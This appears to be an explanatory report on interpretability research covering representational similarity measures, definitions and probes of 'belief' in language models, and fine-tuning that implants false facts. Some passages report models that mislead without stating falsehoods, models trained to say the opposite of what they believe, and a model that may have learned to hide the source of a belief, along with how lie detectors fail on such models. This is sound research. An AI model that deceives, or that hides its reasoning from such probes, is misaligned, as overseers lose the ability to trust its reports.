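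Three measures compare two models by how similar each model's representations of different inputs are to one another. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which Huh and colleagues preferred, finds each input's *k* most similar inputs in both models and calculates the share that appears in both lists. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is close to a correlation between the two models' full tables of pairwise similarities, after subtracting row and column averages. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the pairs of inputs from most to least similar in each model and correlates the rankings.

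| Comparison | Neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| A and C | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

Comparing nearest neighbours makes A more similar to B than to C, because every animal has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, and none does in A and C. CKA gives the opposite ranking because it depends mostly on the large gap between the jellyfish and the rest, and RSA rates the two pairs as equally similar. There are many more measures, and *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for them, covers 24.

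"Representation" in this debate therefore means a pattern of similarities among inputs, which is different from a decodable property. Stretching one direction in a network's activation space tenfold would change the table of similarities, but linear probes could still recover everything they could before. A pattern of similarities is also different from a causally used state. If one copy of the lamp network from the start of this report has its output connected to *h*₁ and another has its output connected to *h*₂, their activations are always the same, so their tables match perfectly, yet they use different units.

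Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a similar mismatch in trained networks. They trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. The specialised networks were about as similar to ordinary networks as ordinary networks were to each other, on both RSA (0.961 and 0.958) and CKA (0.976 for both). But on a measure of how the task is divided among neurons, the specialised networks scored only 0.502 against ordinary networks, while ordinary networks scored 0.958 against each other. The specialised networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits, so the difference that RSA and CKA did not detect affected behaviour.

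The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech in 15 languages with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. RSA, CKA and a third measure, Procrustes, all showed trained models with an advantage of roughly the same size over simple sound features. That advantage was 0.0545, while changing the choice of vowels, but not their number, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average.

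### Growth of alignment with scale

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models with one another. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar tables, while the weak ones differed from each other in many ways. The researchers then used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare image models with language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

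The highest overlap was 0.16 out of a possible 1. At *k* = 10, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 picture and caption pairs. This is still far from a shared representation, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world made of discrete events, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A learner that is trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together ends up, under mild conditions, with

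⟨*f*(*xₐ*), *f*(*x_b*)⟩ = log [ *P*(*xₐ*, *x_b*) / (*P*(*xₐ*) *P*(*x_b*)) ] + *c*

The fraction compares how often two observations occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, and *c* is a constant. Pictures and descriptions each match events one to one, so these frequencies are the same for both. A learner trained on pictures therefore arrives at the same table as one trained on text.

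### Chance alignment in larger models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scale by itself raises the similarity score, so a higher score for larger models isn't enough to show that their representations are more alike.

The first is width, the number of activations in a layer. CKA adds up the squared covariances between every activation in one model and every activation in the other. In unrelated models each covariance is slightly off zero by chance, and squaring makes all these accidents positive, so they can't cancel out. For standardised activations, the expected sum is

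*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the widths and *n* is the number of inputs. After CKA's own rescaling, the chance score still grows roughly in proportion to width divided by *n*. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić asks why two random models that have never seen any data should get a score above zero. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width.

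Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of getting a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores that arise by chance. They take a high percentile of it, τ (the 95th, for example), and rescale the real score *s*:

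*s*_cal = max( (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and a score below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, following the original protocol. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction, so the models seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one.

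The correction may be too strong for CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the highest chance score over all layers depends on properties of each model alone, and can rise with model size fast enough to hide a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop without comparing the models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because the result depends on how the layers are chosen.

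### How local the agreement is

The surviving result also depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which is not very local. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept *k* at 10 but enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

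Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a much shorter distance in a larger collection. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap stays stable if *k* grows with the collection. But pairs of image models, and pairs of language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same enlarged collections. So two models can agree on fine detail, but an image model and a language model don't. On another set of pictures, agreement between image and language models was 83–92% as high as agreement between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA. Koepke and colleagues attribute the difference to CKA's emphasis on coarse structure.

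They also checked whether the original trend held for newer language models, testing 55 models in all. Recent models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did not align better with the image model, although the trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to text prediction.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement is global if one ignores distances. For each model, they build a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. They then count the links that two models share. This number rises with capability even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, but the trend flattens when the lengths of the links must also match. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that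 such links make up about 88% of the shared ones, so the count mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement, as the earlier measure did.

### What the shared pattern is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if all these measures agreed and two models had identical tables, this would not show what either model represents. Alignment compares vehicles, the internal states that carry content, while the hypothesis is about the content itself. In the animal example, model A's table would fit equally well if the model sorted animals by ancestry or by habitat (land or water), so a second model with the same table could be sorting them differently. This is a version of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the "disjunction problem". Landau and Keren conclude that alignment cannot support the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality.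 A stronger case would have to identify the states that carry the content and show how they contribute to the model's success and failure at a task.

They cite Gröger and colleagues as evidence that the problem has practical consequences, but this treats two different problems as one. Gröger and colleagues correct for accidental similarity between two models, whereas the problem of content would remain even if the similarity were perfect and none of it were accidental.

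Some of the evidence Huh and colleagues collected comes closer to what Landau and Keren ask for. In earlier experiments, researchers fed an image model's activations into a language model through a single linear map, and the combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. This is evidence that the language model can use the image model's information, but researchers had to train the map for that purpose, and its success doesn't settle what the activations are about.

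Landau and Keren also describe a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This reading involves no claim about the nature of reality, and it is compatible with the original paper. The paper's idealised proof concerns only how often observations occur together, and Huh and colleagues allow in a footnote to it that an "event" may be no more than a label linking observations. *Reality and Practice* similarly accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics, but treats the Platonic part as an optional addition and suggests that the shared pattern reflects how people use words and pictures.

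The objection about content does not rule out the modest reading, but that reading must also fit the measurements, which so far support coarse agreement between image and language models. Huh and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty, since they expect models to align only as far as their inputs share information. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions improved alignment. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, with RSA still well below the level between two image models.

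The researchers who proposed the hypothesis have responded to criticism mostly in conversation. The team behind the Aristotelian paper discussed it with them before publication, and Brbić told EPFL that their reaction was "very constructive". Phillip Isola, the hypothesis's senior author, told Quanta Magazine in January 2026, before that paper appeared, that finding what models have in common explains more than cataloguing their differences. Alexei Efros, who co-authored *Back into Plato's Cave* and had advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, thinks the differences are more revealing. He gave the example of people visiting art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

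## What counts as a belief in a language model

A network can represent the claim that the earth is flat without treating it as true, so knowing what its internal states represent is not enough to know what it believes. Researchers use "belief" for at least three things: a truth value that a probe can decode from activations, a stable tendency to assert something, and a probability distribution over hidden states. Evidence that a model has a belief in one of these senses is often poor evidence that it has one in the others.

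### Three uses of "belief"

In the truth-value sense, a model believes a statement if a probe for truth classifies its activations on that statement as "true". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tested such a probe on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The truth value decoded from a model's activations can therefore differ from what the model asserts.

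Behavioural accounts define belief by a model's answers, without reference to its activations. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, count a model as believing a statement if its answers consistently agree with it. By that standard, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and consistently says astronauts never reached the moon believes that claim, at least while it plays the part. A truth probe, which reads activations, might mark the claim as false or follow the character's opinion. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing such characters. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

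The probability sense of "belief" comes from the theory of prediction. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of symbols from random processes. The activations encoded how likely each hidden state of the process was, given the symbols so far, and the researchers call this distribution a belief state. These networks have never processed a sentence, so there is no statement whose truth a probe could decode. But a language model may answer a factual question the same way every time without computing any probability that the answer is true.

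### Belief states

One of Shai and colleagues' examples is small enough to work through. A process outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows this rule but starts watching partway through does not know which step comes next. The belief state *η* is the observer's list of three probabilities, one for each step, and every new digit *x* changes it to

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

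The entries of *T*⁽ˣ⁾ are the probabilities that the process outputs *x* while moving from one step to another. The denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*, and dividing by it makes the new list add up to 1.

| Digits seen | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
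| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The forecast for the next digit is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the belief states differ, and so do the forecasts for later digits. The digit after next must be 0 following "0, 1", but is 0 a quarter of the time following "1, 0".

Shai and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next symbol of a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for that symbol. The network's activations still distinguished between these states. Distances between the states in the activations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between the forecasts. Recovering this pattern required activations from all the layers, as it was missing from the last layer alone.

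In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six ready-made language models. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 random processes, which they chose partly because the models could learn to predict them well. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers then changed the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The predictions stayed about as good if the change preserved the right belief state, and became much worse if it substituted an unrelated one. But the models did not make full use of this information. The largest typically predicted only about as well as a program that looks at the last three to five letters.

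*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used English text instead of strings of random letters. A language model wrote the text while being steered along one of eight directions in its activation space. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer trained on this text encoded an ideal observer's belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network scored 0.41 on the same text, despite being trained on text in which the active direction could change to any of the other seven. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 from learning how the direction tends to change.

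In all three studies, the probe's target is what an ideal observer would believe, so a low score could mean that the network has mistaken beliefs or that it has none.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows when its output may be false and people cannot supply the right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels for training. It turns each question into two statements, *x*⁺ with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "no", and trains a probe *p* to give each a probability of being true. The probe minimises

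*L* = (1/*n*) Σ { [*p*(*xᵢ*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*xᵢ*⁻))]² + min[*p*(*xᵢ*⁺), *p*(*xᵢ*⁻)]² }

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so very different probes can get a perfect score:

| What the probe responds to | "The earth is flat" | "The earth is not flat" | "Cats are mammals" | "Cats are not mammals" | Loss |
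|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| falsehood | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| absence of "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

To stop the probe from just detecting "yes" and "no", Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" statements from the activations of each one, and did the same for "no". The loss doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, so they scored each probe by whichever reading was more accurate, which makes 50% the lowest possible score. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

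So CCS found something related to truth in these datasets. Burns and colleagues had assumed that few other features would be as consistent as truth. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is equally consistent. For any such feature *h*, a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has zero loss. The theorem shows only that these probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also checked which ones training finds.

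Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS had previously identified positive and negative reviews well, but its accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice, whose answers everybody copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is less damaging to CCS than the first, because Alice's opinion would help the model predict other people's answers, whereas the random word would not. Standard methods that look for the largest differences between activations, without any consistency requirement, behaved much like CCS, which suggests that consistency was not the main reason for CCS's results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*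 (2024) notes that even after researchers remove the most prominent difference between the paired statements, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

Labels do not solve the problem either. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities, none of them negated. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers:

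| Subject | Plain statements | Negated, with no negations in training | Negated, with negations on the other subject in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would have scored below 20% on the negated facts, so these probes responded to negation but did not track whether the negated sentences were true. CCS did no better, scoring 50 to 57% on pairs of plain and negated sentences, usually because it had learned which sentences contained a negation. At the last layer, the CCS probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, though about half of each were true.

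It is easy to add negated sentences to the training data, but much harder to separate "true" from "true and commonly believed", because researchers can only label statements that people have already settled. Requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1 does not help, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that a Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) probe cannot measure how confident a model is. Probabilities of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation are consistent, but the second term of the loss pushes them towards 1 and 0.

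Later probes rely on fewer of these assumptions. For example, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a classifier with more than two classes. But *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception.

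### Four standards for a belief-like state

In response to these failures, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

| Standard | What it requires | How to test it | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the decoded truth values are mostly right where the model should know the answer | settled facts with clear labels | "true and easy to verify online" |
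| Coherence | the values fit together across negations, combinations and paraphrases | logically related sentences, no labels needed | "true in a particular novel" |
| Uniformity | one decoding method works across subjects | train on cities, test on numbers | "accepted in textbooks" |
| Use | the model relies on the state as it would on a belief | change the state and check whether the answers change to fit | the opinion of a character the model imitates |

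Accuracy comes first because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model trained on bad data could have reasonable beliefs that are false, but they thought reasonableness would be much harder to test. If a state encodes degrees of confidence, researchers can grade it with a scoring rule that rewards reporting one's actual probabilities.

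Coherence also applies to questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. The probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Paraphrases should also get the same value, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity is the most pragmatic standard. A model might track truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read its beliefs on a new subject. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated.

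Levinstein and Herrmann had already explained why use matters, with a story about an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. Someone who reverses all his predictions will forecast prices well using only his opinions, but the reversed predictions are not his beliefs, because he trades on the original ones. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate truth values that the model never uses. To test for use, a researcher could push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it uses the truth value.

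This standard is harder to apply to beliefs than to the discs in Othello-GPT, where the rules of the game determine how the predictions should change. People act differently on the same belief depending on their goals, and accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so a single changed answer is weak evidence of a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree. Even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, and the more fully a state meets the standards, the more useful it is to call it a belief. This is sensible, but they set no thresholds or weights. If one state is 95% accurate and barely affects the output, while another is 75% accurate and strongly affects it, two researchers could apply the standards correctly and disagree about which is closer to a belief.

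### Behavioural accounts and the objection from truth

Ward and colleagues test for belief using only a model's answers. They give the model three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". Their coherence score is how often the model accepts the third statement when it has accepted the first two. Several language models of the time gave fairly accurate and coherent answers, with no clear trend across models. A model that answers "yes" to everything would get a perfect coherence score, so the score means little without the accuracy figures, which they also report. They acknowledge that answers to questions give only limited evidence about belief.

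Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation. They look inside models because a model's behaviour is limited to text and its activations are fully open to inspection. The first reason has weakened as models have begun to use tools, which gives researchers more behaviour to study.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise an objection that neither probing a model nor questioning it can answer. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model's states represent the world, but ask whether any of them are beliefs. On their view, a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. Training on text alone selects internal states for how well they help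 to predict text, so a false state that predicts well is not defective by that standard. Even an accurate world model would therefore not consist of beliefs, because its accuracy would only be a means to better predictions.

Hofweber and colleagues leave open that a chatbot could have beliefs even if the model it was built from had none. Developers usually fine-tune the original model further with human ratings, which can reward truthful answers, so truth may become a standard for the chatbot's states. However, Burns and colleagues warn that human raters can reward only what looks true to them, so this training may not select for truth on questions the raters cannot check.

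Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier answered the simpler argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot track truth. They argued that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans still track truth some of the time because it is useful. This does not refute Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a model's states may be accurate. But they still need to explain why selection for prediction would stop a model's states from having truth as their standard, if selection for reproduction did not stop human states from having it. Their view also makes belief depend on a model's history. If two networks had identical weights but only one had been trained for truthfulness, only that one might have beliefs, and no experiment on the networks themselves could tell them apart.

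### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Researchers can test several criteria at once by giving a model a false belief and checking how closely it resembles the model's ordinary knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news dated after the end of the model's training data to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit (which edits a model's weights directly) and synthetic document fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, they trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

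They tested what they call belief depth in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend only indirectly on the false fact. For example, believing that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should affect the model's code for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue against that fact. To test internal representation, they applied truth probes.

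| Test | System prompt | Direct editing | Document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the fact in related tasks | mostly | rarely | mostly |
| keeps to it under challenge | often gives it up | often gives it up | mostly, except for blatant falsehoods |
| standard probe classifies it as true | mostly | less often | mostly |
| stricter probe cannot tell it from a true fact | no | no | only for the most plausible facts |

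The criteria give the most clearly conflicting results in the system-prompt column. A standard truth probe and behaviour on related tasks both suggest that a model prompted with a false fact believes it, but a few rounds of argument often make the model change its answer.

Different tests of what a model believes may disagree, even for a single model. A model fine-tuned on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

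For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 subjects they left unaltered. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those implanted by fine-tuning about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe may be able to distinguish an implanted fact from a true one even if the model believes both. One of these probes partly responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

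These tests cover much of what Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, but Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the truth directions they found with probes.

Document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts, with the relevant tagged fact before each document, and tested it on new facts. A response counts as belief only if the model acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of responses that counted as belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

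The condition about sources makes a large difference. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% did so without mentioning where it came from. The condition also changes which facts count as easy to implant. Fictional events from after the training data were among the most convincing in Slocum and colleagues' study, but Sutradhar and Roger's model fell short on these events because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

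Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate on most tests, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to hide its source. So they also examined the model's activations, using a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. When the tag contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the original model, but in the trained models they were about as rare as for true facts. This suggests that the trained models were not silently rejecting the fact, although a model that went along with the fact without assessing it might also produce few such words. When users pushed back, the belief was weaker than after ordinary document fine-tuning.

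Trained-in beliefs can also be used to test the probes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) prepared 13 models that believe the opposite of what they say, and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks. Four lie detectors had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in that reasoning.

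## Tests for calling an internal state a representation

The standards for belief cover only one kind of representation. A more basic question is what makes an internal state a representation at all. In 2017 the philosopher William Ramsey complained that theories of the mind were moving towards the loose machine-learning usage, "an utterly vacuous outlook" on which a state counts as a representation just by having some effect on the processing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes this complaint and proposes four stricter conditions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, had already proposed three criteria for language models, with an experiment to test each. Both lists draw on an older debate about how a brain state can be about one thing and not another.

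### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

If a state represents whatever causes it, as one simple answer has it, then it can never misrepresent anything. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity occurs when a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a fox in poor light. Most people would say that the pattern means "dog" and that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But if the pattern represents whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox", which is true of the fox, so the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the causes can always be joined by "or" to give a rival account of what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the problem's best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

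The pattern might have other unwanted causes besides foxes, such as a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" Seeing a dog also always involves an image of the dog on the retina, so "dog image on the retina" fits the causes as well as "dog" does. One early remedy was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. This excludes the fox and the drug but not the question or the retinal image, which also occur in normal conditions.

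Other philosophers look at what the state is for. Ruth Millikan distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer, and David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. If they hide under bushes, and hiding helps them survive only when an eagle is overhead, the call means "eagle". A call set off by a pigeon is then a false alarm rather than a true report of "eagle or pigeon".

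In Nicholas Shea's related account, a representation has a relationship to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and takes part in internal processing that serves a task or function. A system can get its functions from learning as well as from natural selection, which makes the account attractive for neural networks. Whether a representation is correct helps explain why the system succeeds or fails at its task.

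Appealing to function does not settle whether the frog's response is about food or about small moving objects, and no solution to the disjunction problem has general support. Knowing the objective engineers wrote down for a neural network does not settle its function either. Harding points out that engineers usually train a language model on one objective and fine-tune it on another, and that users then give it tasks nobody trained it for. Harding therefore lets the researcher stipulate the task.

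### Harding's three criteria

In Harding's framework, a task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

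The test for information is a probe that succeeds on inputs it was not trained on.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the change must have this effect on every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Harding suggests linear probes that are no larger than necessary. The change must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly the same. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the loss of that information.

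Harding credits a referee with an example of this last requirement. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the intervention makes the two equally likely, this is evidence that the model was using the subject's number (singular or plural). If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. The intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

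To test for misrepresentation, a researcher picks an input on which the network fails, moves the activations towards the true value of the property, and checks whether the output improves. Harding gives a hypothetical example in which BERT, an early language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. BERT could misrepresent the word's part of speech only if it had some information about parts of speech.

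No experiment fully meets these requirements, since nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding treats them as an ideal that experiments can meet more or less closely. For example, a researcher can train several probes and compare the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman's list applies to any organised physical system, including people and fish. An internal state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions:

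- **Information:** *R* carries information about *z*.
- **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, where "robust" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- **Role:** *R* is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman explains the conditions with a paper map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map only to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting what it shows about the streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but drivers don't use that information. Yetman concludes that the map represents the streets and not the ink.

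An experiment with colours illustrates robust behaviour. Researchers gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%, which memorised pairs could not explain. When they shuffled the pairs at random, the figure was 13%.

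Yetman argues that behaviour alone cannot establish that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, but may also have turned right at every junction and arrived by luck. Yetman therefore proposes looking for internal evidence, using probes to test the first two conditions and interventions to test the last two, and finds that Othello-GPT's encoding of the board meets all four.

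A probe reads *h*₂ in the lamp network perfectly, but the network as it stands cannot use that information. Yetman is therefore too quick to infer that a network can exploit information if a well-chosen probe can decode it.

A similar doubt applies to another of Yetman's examples, a pattern in the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers raised it to ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge unprompted and claimed to be the bridge. This shows that an extreme value affects the output, but it does not test whether ordinary values help the model to talk about the bridge when the subject comes up, which the behaviour condition also requires.

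### A worked example: singular and plural subjects

Both lists require information, which Yetman and Harding measure as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

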